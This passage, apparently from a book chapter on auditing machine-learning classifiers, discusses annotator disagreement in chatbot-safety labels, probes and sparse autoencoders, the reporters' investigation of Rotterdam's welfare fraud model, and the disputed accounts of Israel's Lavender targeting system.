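The researchers then studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations. Annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, even if the user had written something vile. The researchers therefore added concepts that describe who did what, such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted one rule to each person's labels and another to reference labels from safety experts, then looked for clauses that appeared only in the individual's rule.

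Some people labelled conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, even though the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. A third group objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which might encourage the user to continue.

Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern a failure to carry out the task and treat the other two as signs of an ambiguous policy. They could tell these apart only by reading the instructions alongside the extra clauses. The instructions were to judge the reply, so people who judged the user had not followed them. The policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was an adequate response, so the annotators had adopted one reasonable reading and the experts another. Better training would address the failure to follow instructions, but whoever owns the policy would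 need to resolve the ambiguity. Taking the majority label, as many projects do, would hide both problems.

The labels cannot show whether an annotator misread an instruction or understood it and rejected it. An annotator might reject it, for example, because they believe a friendly answer to abuse is harmful in itself. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals who disagrees about what, "but not why". The project's managers could interview the few people whose rules contain the clause, which would take much less work than collecting reasons for all 43,050 labels.

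The evidence for any one person's rule is also thin. The accuracy figures cover language models and whole datasets, not individual people, and many different rules can fit 350 labels. For demographic groups such as age groups, the researchers checked whether the clauses unique to one group applied to the conversations on which that group disagreed with others, and the clauses often did. For example, the rule for millennials had a clause about the chatbot responding to false claims by being kind and changing the subject. It applied to a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth was flat and the chatbot brought up Mount Everest. The researchers warn against using such rules to predict what any individual will decide.

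### Applying the method to an opaque classifier

In the study, the fitted rules matched about 80% of the labels from GPT-4o, whose internals are not public, which suggests that the method can work on opaque classifiers. A classifier is in some ways easier to study than a person, because the auditor can have it label thousands of extra files and can edit any of them.

At the benefits office, the auditor would fit one rule to the classifier's labels and another to labels from the officials who drafted the criteria. Suppose the classifier's rule has two clauses that the officials' rule lacks, one covering people who share a postcode with a convicted person and one covering that person's former flatmates. The first clause is an error, because a stranger in the same postcode is not a "close associate" on any reasonable reading. The second needs a ruling, because the criteria don't settle whether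 former flatmates count. The auditor can separate labels that contradict the criteria from labels that fill a gap in them, even though it makes little sense to say that a classifier misunderstood its instructions.

The reference rule would be hard to fit. If 2% of claimants qualify, a random sample of 350 files includes about seven qualifying claimants, too few to infer how the officials decide. The auditor would have to add files from claimants who are likely to qualify.

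The list of concepts also limits what the rule can contain. If "changed bank account" isn't listed, the program may choose another fact that tends to accompany it, and the rule will look plausible but identify the wrong cause. Tan and colleagues' test for missing facts could help. Oesterling and colleagues assumed that no concept makes a text safer, but a benefits policy might exempt anyone who reported the fraud. To handle that exemption, the auditor would have to list "did not report the fraud" as a concept or choose a form of rule that allows exceptions.

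### Concepts in the model's internal activity

Probes and sparse autoencoders do examine the model's internals. As a language model processes a file, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates through a series of layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. To test whether the benefits model represents that a claimant and her convicted brother live apart, an auditor collects files in which relatives live together and files in which they don't, records the activations at one layer, and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new files, that layer's activations contain information about whether relatives live together.

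The model may still not use that information to choose a label. To check, the auditor keeps the file the same and shifts the model's activations in the direction that the probe associates with living apart. If the label changes from "investigate" to "leave alone", the label probably depends on that information. But any large shift might change the label by disrupting the model, so the auditor should also try shifts of the same size in random directions.

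An auditor has to name a concept before training a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds candidate concepts without being given any. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. They usually name a feature by showing a language model some texts that activate it strongly and some that don't, and asking how the first group differs. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and manipulated that feature to produce a chatbot that brought up the bridge in its answers.

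An auditor could list the features most active on flagged files and look for any that don't correspond to the criteria. The auditor could then suppress such a feature and have the classifier relabel the files to see whether the labels depend on it.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Recent tests have been discouraging for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared these autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the method that did best on practice cases and scored it on new ones, once choosing from only the simpler methods and once with probes built on autoencoder features as well. Adding the autoencoder probes changed the choice on 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoders gave no consistent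 advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

The features could also be narrower than their names. One feature identified mentions of a living room almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation. Another was automatically named "names of researchers and scientific authors" but picked out things connected with Italy.

Two of their examples are relevant to auditing. In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human writing, one feature separated the two fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers found that the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. A classifier trained on this dataset could score well by checking the last character. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature did not match the labels on sentences that turned out to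 be mislabelled. The researchers could have made both discoveries with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, although the autoencoder feature did better on the mislabelled sentences.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) replies that such comparisons test autoencoders on the wrong task. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activations, so it has no obvious advantage in detecting a concept the researcher has already named. The paper argues that autoencoders are better suited to listing concepts nobody has named, including ones that bias a model's output. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree, because a single probe combines everything relevant into one measure, while an autoencoder can separate it into many features.

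A more serious doubt is whether the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what the autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two set-ups, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mostly the common features, so an auditor relying on them could miss a rare but improper cue.

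The researchers then used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and just as well on making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). A feature's sensible name therefore does not prove that the model uses that concept. Even if suppressing the feature changes a label, the name may not describe what the auditor suppressed, so it is worth making the corresponding edit to the file itself.

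### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected cue

Auditors most need help finding cues that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such cues by planting some in image classifiers. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to rely on the tag. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images made the model choose the associated label more than 85% of the time.

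Attribution highlighted the tag in images that carried it. Explanations of images without the tag gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong, and an auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at those images. None of the attribution methods reliably exposed a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Attribution also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it, which could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that those models relied on it.

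In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible planted cues. These are the median ratings for the faulty models:

| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
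| Attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but they rejected a faulty model only when they saw the concept test and had been warned. Some of the caution was misplaced, since most of the warned groups also gave sound models a median rating of 3. The warned group that saw attribution gave them a median of 4.

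This study covered only older image models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. Other research shows that an audited party can deliberately make explanations misleading.

Some newer methods search more directly for the cues a classifier uses. *UNBOX* (2026) describes what an image classifier responds to, using only the probabilities the classifier returns. For the label "daisy", it described background vegetation rather than the flower.

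*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by checking cases where a suspected cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. The benefits auditor could do the same with files that don't meet the criteria. Suppose the classifier flags 30% of the files that share a postcode with a convicted person and 1% of those that don't. The gap suggests that the classifier relies on the postcode or on something correlated with it, such as the surgery. Because the check can't tell these apart, *UNMASK* uses it only to choose which cues to test with edited cases. Like any comparison with reference labels, the check also requires a settled reading of the criteria.

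### Deciding whether the learned rule is a fair reading

Even if all these methods work and show that the classifier flags people who have lent money to someone convicted of fraud, they don't settle whether a lender is a "close associate". Hart and Dworkin would approach that question differently, but neither could find the answer in the model's activations. The office still has to decide, though the decision is harder to avoid once the auditor can tell it exactly what its classifier treats as close association.

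Some cues need no such decision, because no reasonable reading of the criteria allows them. A full stop at the end of a text is not what anyone means by "written by AI", a hospital's tag is not a stage of puberty, and changing a bank account does not make someone a close associate of a convicted person. The office would have to change its criteria, which cover close associates, before it could use a changed bank account as a reason to investigate, even if people who change accounts commit fraud more often.

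The auditor can then measure how much the cue matters by removing the change of account from all 300 flagged files and running the classifier on them again. If 90 labels switch to "leave alone", the decision to flag those 90 people depended on a fact that isn't in the rule. Caseworkers can read those files first to see whether any of the 90 meet the criteria anyway.

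## A deployed system opened to outsiders: Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it used a learned classifier to help decide whose benefits to re-examine. The model took 315 facts about each recipient, such as age, sex and command of Dutch, and returned a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. Some investigators only checked bank statements and proof of address, while others visited people's homes, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

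Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its source code and most of its training data. This let them test a system that a government had used on real people and compare its scores with how the city had built it.

### How the reporters got the materials

The reporters made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city also sent a ranked list of the model's inputs, its own performance tests and a handbook for its data scientists. It handed over the model file later, when faced with possible court action.

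The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of charts showing how each input was distributed. The page's source code contained the individual records behind the charts. The city later confirmed the leak and said "this should not have happened". The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters decided to use the data and delete it after publication.

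These records omitted the training labels, which showed whom investigators had found in breach of the rules, and did not mark which people the city had picked at random.

| Material | What the reporters could check with it |
|---|---|
| Ranked list of inputs | Which personal facts the model used, including possible proxies for ethnicity |
| Source code | How the city trained the model and which bias tests it had written |
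| The city's performance tests | How well the model predicted the results of past investigations |
| Model file | What score any real or invented person would get |
| Training records without labels | Which groups were missing from the data, and how scores changed when a fact changed |
| Training labels (withheld) | Whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others |

Lighthouse Reports' earlier article, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, presented a partial audit done without the training data. The audit covered data quality, reliability, transparency and accuracy.

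The code alone did not show how officials had used it. For example, it included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The city said it had never run that script, though it had done similar tests.

### What counted as a positive label

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's draft report on an early version of the model, defines the model's target as "onrechtmatigheid" (unlawfulness), meaning that a person received more benefit than they were entitled to. The project team chose not to predict deliberate fraud because the available data could not always show intent.

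A past case got a positive label if the investigation had led to any of these results:

- an amount to be repaid
- the end of the benefit
- an adjustment to the benefit

This rule does not separate honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. Lighthouse Reports tested a later version, used in 2020 and 2021, and found that its labels also covered both.

Fraud in the legal sense generally requires an intention to deceive, but Dutch welfare recipients can breach their duty to report changes in their finances and living situation by misunderstanding a form. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) also points out that a re-examination is not formally a fraud investigation. A fraud investigation is a separate procedure that requires concrete evidence. In a parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament,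 the government relayed the city's statement that the algorithm estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect it. But the labels did not record fraud as such, so even this description overstated what the algorithm did.

The labelling rule was also broader than the city's target. It counted any adjustment to a benefit, whether the payment went down or up. On a literal reading, someone the city had been underpaying could get a positive label.

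Training a model on labels that don't separate mistakes from fraud can make some groups look dishonest. People who struggle with Dutch may make more errors on Dutch forms. The model would then learn to give them higher scores, which officials could take as a sign of fraud. Julia Dressel, an expert on technology in criminal justice, made this criticism to WIRED. The reporters could not test whether this had happened because they did not have the labels.

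### Only investigated people had labels

The model's training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article. This creates a selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases that somebody chose to examine. Rotterdam had chosen some people at random, others after anonymous tips, and others in themed checks, such as one on all the men in one postcode. About half of the people in the training data had a positive label, compared with about 21% of those chosen at random.

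This can mislead a model. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women receive too much benefit. The city investigates 500 men at random and finds 100 overpayments. It also investigates 500 women after tips, half of which are right, and finds 250. In the resulting data, women appear two and a half times as likely as men to be overpaid, although the true rates are equal. Rotterdam declined to give details of how it had selected the people in its data, so outsiders could not check for this effect.

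The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input by far, and younger people got higher scores. The model may have learned a trend from older recipients and extended it to people under 27.

The city also trained later versions of the model on the results of investigations it had prompted. This can create a feedback loop, because the people a model selects become training examples for the next version. In the city's 2017 pilot, everyone in the high-risk group had been investigated before.

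The project team had found a different fault in its first dataset, which recorded people's details as they stood after an investigation. A model trained on it rated recipients who lived in Breda or Suriname as much more likely to be in breach. Only Rotterdam residents can receive the city's benefits, so investigators had probably discovered these addresses and updated the files. The team fixed this by reconstructing what the city had known about each person before the investigation began.

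### From a caseworker's comment to a risk score

Of the 315 inputs, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as their opinion of a person's appearance or ability to cope with setbacks. The system converted any text in the comment field to 1 and an empty field to 0, so a comment that a client "shows no desire to achieve results" produced the same input as a comment that the client does show such a desire. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would affect a risk score.

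The 1 or 0 then goes into a gradient boosting machine, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, and each result determines the next test. One test might be whether the comment field contains anything. After the last test, the tree outputs a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and combined their numbers into the risk score.

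The same comment can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's, depending on the other answers. Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude". When the reporters tested the model on an invented migrant worker, leaving such fields empty slightly raised the score. An auditor who read only the caseworker's notes would have had no reason to expect this increase.

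### What happened when reporters changed one fact

To isolate the effect of an input, the reporters altered copies of the training records. For example, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in another. They scored both copies and counted how many people exceeded the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top 10% of scores in the original records. They also compared groups in the unaltered records.

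| Comparison | People as recorded | Only this fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement, compared with people who have | Almost twice as likely to exceed the threshold | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parents, compared with everyone in the data | Almost 1.7 times the overall rate | 1.09 times, for parents of one child |
| Women's average score, compared with men's | 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |

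One column compares groups as they appear in the data, and the other shows the effect of changing a single fact about a person. Parents exceeded the threshold much more often than other people, but having a child explained little of the gap. Most of it came from facts that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Changing only a person's sex produced a larger difference than the raw comparison between women and men, because other facts about the women in the data partly offset the effect of sex.

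The small effects of individual inputs added up. About 20 inputs described some aspect of language, and changing everyone's Dutch from strong to poor made people 2.22 times as likely to exceed the threshold. More than five times as many people exceeded it when the reporters gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

WIRED illustrated this with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number meant greater risk. The reporters then changed the profile to that of a woman with two children who had recently left a long relationship and was struggling to pay bills. These changes moved the profile up 11,902 places, past the point where an investigation became likely. The reporters estimated the ranks from simulated scores because they did not have the city's full list.

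Some altered records described unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters reduced this problem by changing linked facts together. They also repeated the tests on artificial records, mostly with similar results. Sex was one exception, because men in the artificial data exceeded the threshold slightly more often than women until the reporters held other facts constant. In the city's pilot of an earlier model, women made up 44% of the high-risk group and 58% of the random group. So being recorded as female raised a person's risk score in the later model, but this does not show that the city investigated more women than men every year.

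### How well the model found breaches

Before rolling out the model, the city tested it on new cases. Investigators re-examined 151 people drawn at random from the 1,000 with the highest scores, and 101 drawn at random from all recipients. The investigators did not know which group each person came from, which protected the test from the bias that Harbison and colleagues warned about in document review.

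| Result | High-risk group | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Repayment demanded | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Either or both | 40.4% | 30.7% |

The municipality of Rotterdam concluded that the model worked. The difference in benefits ended was statistically significant, but the overall difference was not (p = 0.13). With samples of this size, the true overall advantage could plausibly range from slightly below zero to about 22 percentage points. The model was no better than chance at finding people who owed money.

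The model's advantage in finding benefits to end is also hard to interpret. When officials checked the lists before the pilot, 8% of the high-scoring people had already left welfare for work or study, compared with 3% of the random group. The project team suspected that the model was unintentionally predicting who would soon find a job. Some of those people would have faced an investigation just before they stopped needing benefits.

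The city's own tests found that the later model was 50% more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed one of the performance charts for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right. But if 21% of randomly chosen recipients are in breach, a 50% improvement means about 32% of flagged recipients are, so roughly two out of three people selected for investigation would have done nothing wrong, even by accident.

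### The review that led to the suspension

The city's court of audit had raised some of the same problems two years before the reporters published their results. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), found that nobody could trace how officials had made ethical choices about the model, and that recipients could not see what part the model had played in their selection. It also warned that using low literacy as an input could bias the results. The city's executive accepted all six of the report's recommendations. Days after the report came out, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) urged the council to stop profiling recipients until it knew whether this was lawful.

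The city suspended the model later that year. A second WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center attributes the decision to the auditors' findings on transparency and bias. The abstract of a later academic chapter credits the reporters' 2023 investigation, but the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, a government record, shows that the city has not used the algorithm since the beginning of 2022. The reporters' tests measured the bias in much more detail, but the auditors' review had already led the city to stop using the model.

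Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city had changed which inputs the model used four times before abandoning it. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. Accenture, the consulting firm that built the first version, said it had handed the city a "startup model" in 2018. By January 2023, the city was assessing the privacy risks of a new algorithm for re-examinations (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)*, 2023).

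### Disagreements about what the tests mean

The reporters mainly compared how often the model flagged different groups. This comparison does not account for the possibility that one group breaks the rules more often than another. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges this limitation, which it could not overcome without the labels. Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva, a researcher at Amnesty International, told WIRED that using such a characteristic to select people is enough to establish discrimination, even if it does not raise their scores. She thinks this applies even if the city was right about how often each group breaks the rules. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights similarly considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk on the basis of language.

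Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found the problem without testing the model. Audits like the reporters' are often difficult before a system is in use, they say, but anyone can examine a list of its inputs in advance. They compared the inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy and found the same suspicion of migrant mothers in both. They also noticed that the list lacked obvious facts, such as how much benefit a person had received and whether they met the conditions for it.

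Their method could have prompted useful questions in 2017, but it cannot replace a test of the model. The ranking they used gives age an importance of 100, number of children 10.85 and being a woman 9.90. These figures measure how much the model relied on each input, but not whether the input raised or lowered the score. The reporters needed the model file to find that out.

El Aazani and colleagues convened an independent committee to judge whether a city should use each input. The committee rejected sex, postcode, literacy, number of children and caseworkers' views of assertiveness. It accepted age, which had the largest effect in the reporters' tests, along with missed appointments and living arrangements. The committee thought algorithmic profiling could be acceptable under strict conditions, but that with a model as complex as Rotterdam's, the city could not adequately explain to people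 why it had chosen them.

### What auditors have seen elsewhere

Few outsiders have had comparable access. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* describes American agencies that withheld even test results as trade secrets. In the Dutch municipality of Nissewaard, the research organisation TNO found it difficult to check how a private company was using its welfare fraud algorithm, according to another answer published by the Tweede Kamer. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) reports a more basic problem in Utrecht, where city staff did not always follow the rules on algorithms, which left it unclear whether they had done enough to reduce the risks.

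*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency's system, comes closer in one respect. It uses five years of real decisions, so the researchers could follow differences between groups through the recruitment process and over time, whereas the Rotterdam reporters had one version of a model and no record of outcomes. But the system helped with recruitment, not fraud detection. *Applied and Filtered* also notes that independent evaluations of deployed public systems remain rare, despite extensive research on welfare and employment algorithms.

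### Counting the people the model missed

With the model and its inputs, the reporters could establish that it used proxies for ethnicity and penalised people for poor Dutch. The documents showed that its training labels were a poor record of fraud. The reporters could not determine from this material how many people in breach of the rules the model had missed, because recipients whom nobody investigated have no label.

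The city was in a better position, because it also investigated people at random. If 21% of 30,000 recipients are in breach, the total is about 6,300. Suppose the city investigates the 3,000 people with the highest scores, and the model is 50% better than chance in that group. It would find about 945 of the 6,300, a recall of 15%. Investigating 3,000 people chosen at random would find 10% of the breaches. This estimate is rough, because the 50% figure may not apply to exactly that group, and breach rates in the city's random samples ranged from about 10% to 31%.

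Regular random checks would improve the estimate and provide fairer training data. El Aazani and colleagues recommend combining them with other ways of selecting people, partly to break feedback loops. But Rotterdam's labelling rule gives a misunderstood form the same label as a false identity, even when the person was checked at random. To learn how many deliberate frauds its model missed, the city would also have to record whether each person had meant to deceive it.

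## Testimony and inquiries about secret military targeting systems

Armed forces do not normally let outsiders run the systems that help them choose whom or what to bomb. The public knows about these systems mostly from insiders who talk to journalists, from official statements and from counts of the dead. A wrong label can kill someone, but the evidence is much thinner than in Rotterdam, where reporters could run the city's model themselves and see what changed a score.

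### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

In October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel, and Israel went to war in Gaza. Six months later, the journalist Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) described an AI system that had reportedly marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as potential bombing targets. His report, for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

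According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers had gathered evidence against each one by hand. After the October attack, the officers said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

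Lavender reportedly learned the characteristics of known members and searched for those characteristics in everyone else. Human Rights Watch (2024) gives more technical detail, based on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

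The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which some training examples are labelled positive (here, suspected militants) and the rest are unlabelled. The unlabelled people would have included both civilians and militants whom Israel had not discovered, so the data contained no confirmed civilians. Without further assumptions, nobody could calculate from such data how often the model mistook a civilian for a militant. The tool may also have had a selective labels problem like Rotterdam's. If the known members were mostly commanders, the model learned how commanders behave and was then used to find junior fighters, who may behave differently.

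The commander of Unit 8200 published a book under a pen name about building a "target machine". Its examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often, though it does not mention Lavender. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in a war. Human Rights Watch says that without access to Lavender, outsiders cannot fully know which facts raise a person's score.

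### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the central claims. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

A longer IDF statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the military's procedures. A trained human analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. Analysts cannot rely solely on a person's presence in the Lavender database. The IDF says such tools reduce mistakes by helping analysts find relevant, up-to-date information.

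The IDF describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Abraham's sources say the army authorised them to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence, so by their account the conflict can't be explained by officers breaking the rules. The accounts also conflict over what Lavender is. The 2023 presentation supports the officers on this, because the head of AI spoke of ranking people and setting a threshold. He also stressed that humans made the final decisions, which is the IDF's position.

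| Claim | Basis in Abraham's report | The IDF's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant | Several officers, plus slides and footage of a lecture about a similar tool | Lavender is a database, and the IDF uses no AI that makes such predictions |
| It marked as many as 37,000 people | Four officers | There is no such kill list |
| Its training data included civil defence workers | One person who worked with the team that trained it | No specific reply in either statement |
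| Officers used a lower threshold on days without enough targets | B. | No specific reply in either statement |
| A sample showed 90% accuracy | Officers, number not given | No figure in either statement |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | B. | Analysts must examine every target independently |

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compares the two accounts and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

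With that access, an inquiry could resolve much of the dispute from ordinary records. If the software logged when an officer opened and approved each target, the logs would show whether officers spent about 20 seconds on each one. The inquiry could also look for cases where officers rejected a person the system had marked, as McMahon looked for grants that Fox had kept despite ChatGPT's answer. It could use a history of the thresholds and a list of the training examples to test two of the claims that rest on a single witness.

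### Who counted as an operative

Abraham's sources describe an unclear criterion for who counts as a Hamas operative. One asked whether it includes someone who helps the organisation but draws no salary, or a former member, and called it "a vague boundary".

The person who worked with the training team said that its members "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely". They had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers, and he did not consider these employees militants. He added that including them was a mistake even if one believes they deserve to be killed. Because of the bad labels, a model that learns from their communications becomes more likely to flag other people who communicate as civilians do, including people with no connection to the ministry.

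Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about the word "terrorist". Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and detained people for belonging to them. If the army used similarly broad definitions to train a targeting tool, the tool would be more likely to mark civilians. Human Rights Watch has no direct evidence that the army did this.

B. told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing, because "it depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He said the army at times defined the term more broadly, and Lavender then began marking police officers and civil defence staff. He could have meant that officers lowered the score needed to mark someone, or that the team changed whom it counted as an operative in the training data. A lower threshold marks more people under the same definition, usually with more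 errors, while a new definition changes what counts as an error. An auditor would need to know which change had happened before judging whether the extra police officers were mistakes.

### The sample behind the 90% figure

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90% accurate, and the army then approved its widespread use.

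The sample included only people Lavender had selected, so the figure estimates precision. If it is true and applies to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. Abraham does not give the exact size of the sample. With 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either side, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked.

The larger uncertainty is what the reviewers counted as correct. Abraham first says Lavender was 90% accurate at identifying "an individual's affiliation with Hamas". Later he says the army knew the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different standards, because a police officer employed by the Hamas government is arguably affiliated with Hamas but may not belong to its military wing.

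Suppose the reviewers confirmed that 270 of 300 people were affiliated with Hamas, but 45 of those were police officers, civil defence workers or unpaid helpers. Precision would be 90% for affiliation with Hamas but only 75% (225 ÷ 300) for membership of the military wing. If the criterion were membership of the military wing, 9,250 of the 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. These numbers are invented, but the real ones could be worked out if the army kept the review sheets and the sheets recorded each person's role.

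The reviewers may also have agreed too readily, since they presumably knew that Lavender had marked everyone in the sample. If they confirmed half of the wrong labels, about 7,400 people were wrongly marked instead of 3,700. The reviewers might have used some of the same surveillance data as Lavender. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, and a reviewer who saw only the phone's history could make the same mistake.

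### Why the figure says nothing about recall

The reported check covered only people whom Lavender had marked, so it didn't measure recall. The IDF says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants. If 33,300 of the marked people were militants, recall was 83% if Gaza had 40,000 militants in total and 42% if it had 80,000.

According to B., commanders kept demanding new targets, and officers responded by lowering the threshold. Without an estimate of recall, they could not tell how many militants remained to be found among people with lower scores. Recall might matter less to an army that already has more targets than it can attack.

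### Why the figure lapses when the threshold moves

Suppose Lavender marked 20,000 people when the army checked it, and 18,000 were militants. Officers then lowered the threshold and marked another 17,000 people. These people had lower scores, so perhaps only 60% of them were militants.

| | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
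| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Total | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

In this invented case, an officer who still relied on the 90% figure would expect 3,700 people to be wrongly marked, when the actual number is 8,800. The average of 76% also hides how weak the evidence was against the people added last, four in ten of whom were not militants.

Abraham does not report the threshold at which the army took its sample or whether it repeated the check after a change. If the army took the sample when the threshold was unusually low, precision could later have exceeded 90%. The army needed a new sample for each threshold it used and another whenever the team changed the training data.

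### The legal duty to verify

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish between civilians and military targets. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is military. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Renato Wolf, 2025) examines how this duty applies to AI that proposes targets for people to approve. Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which can bind states that have not joined the treaty. He uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming they are accurate.

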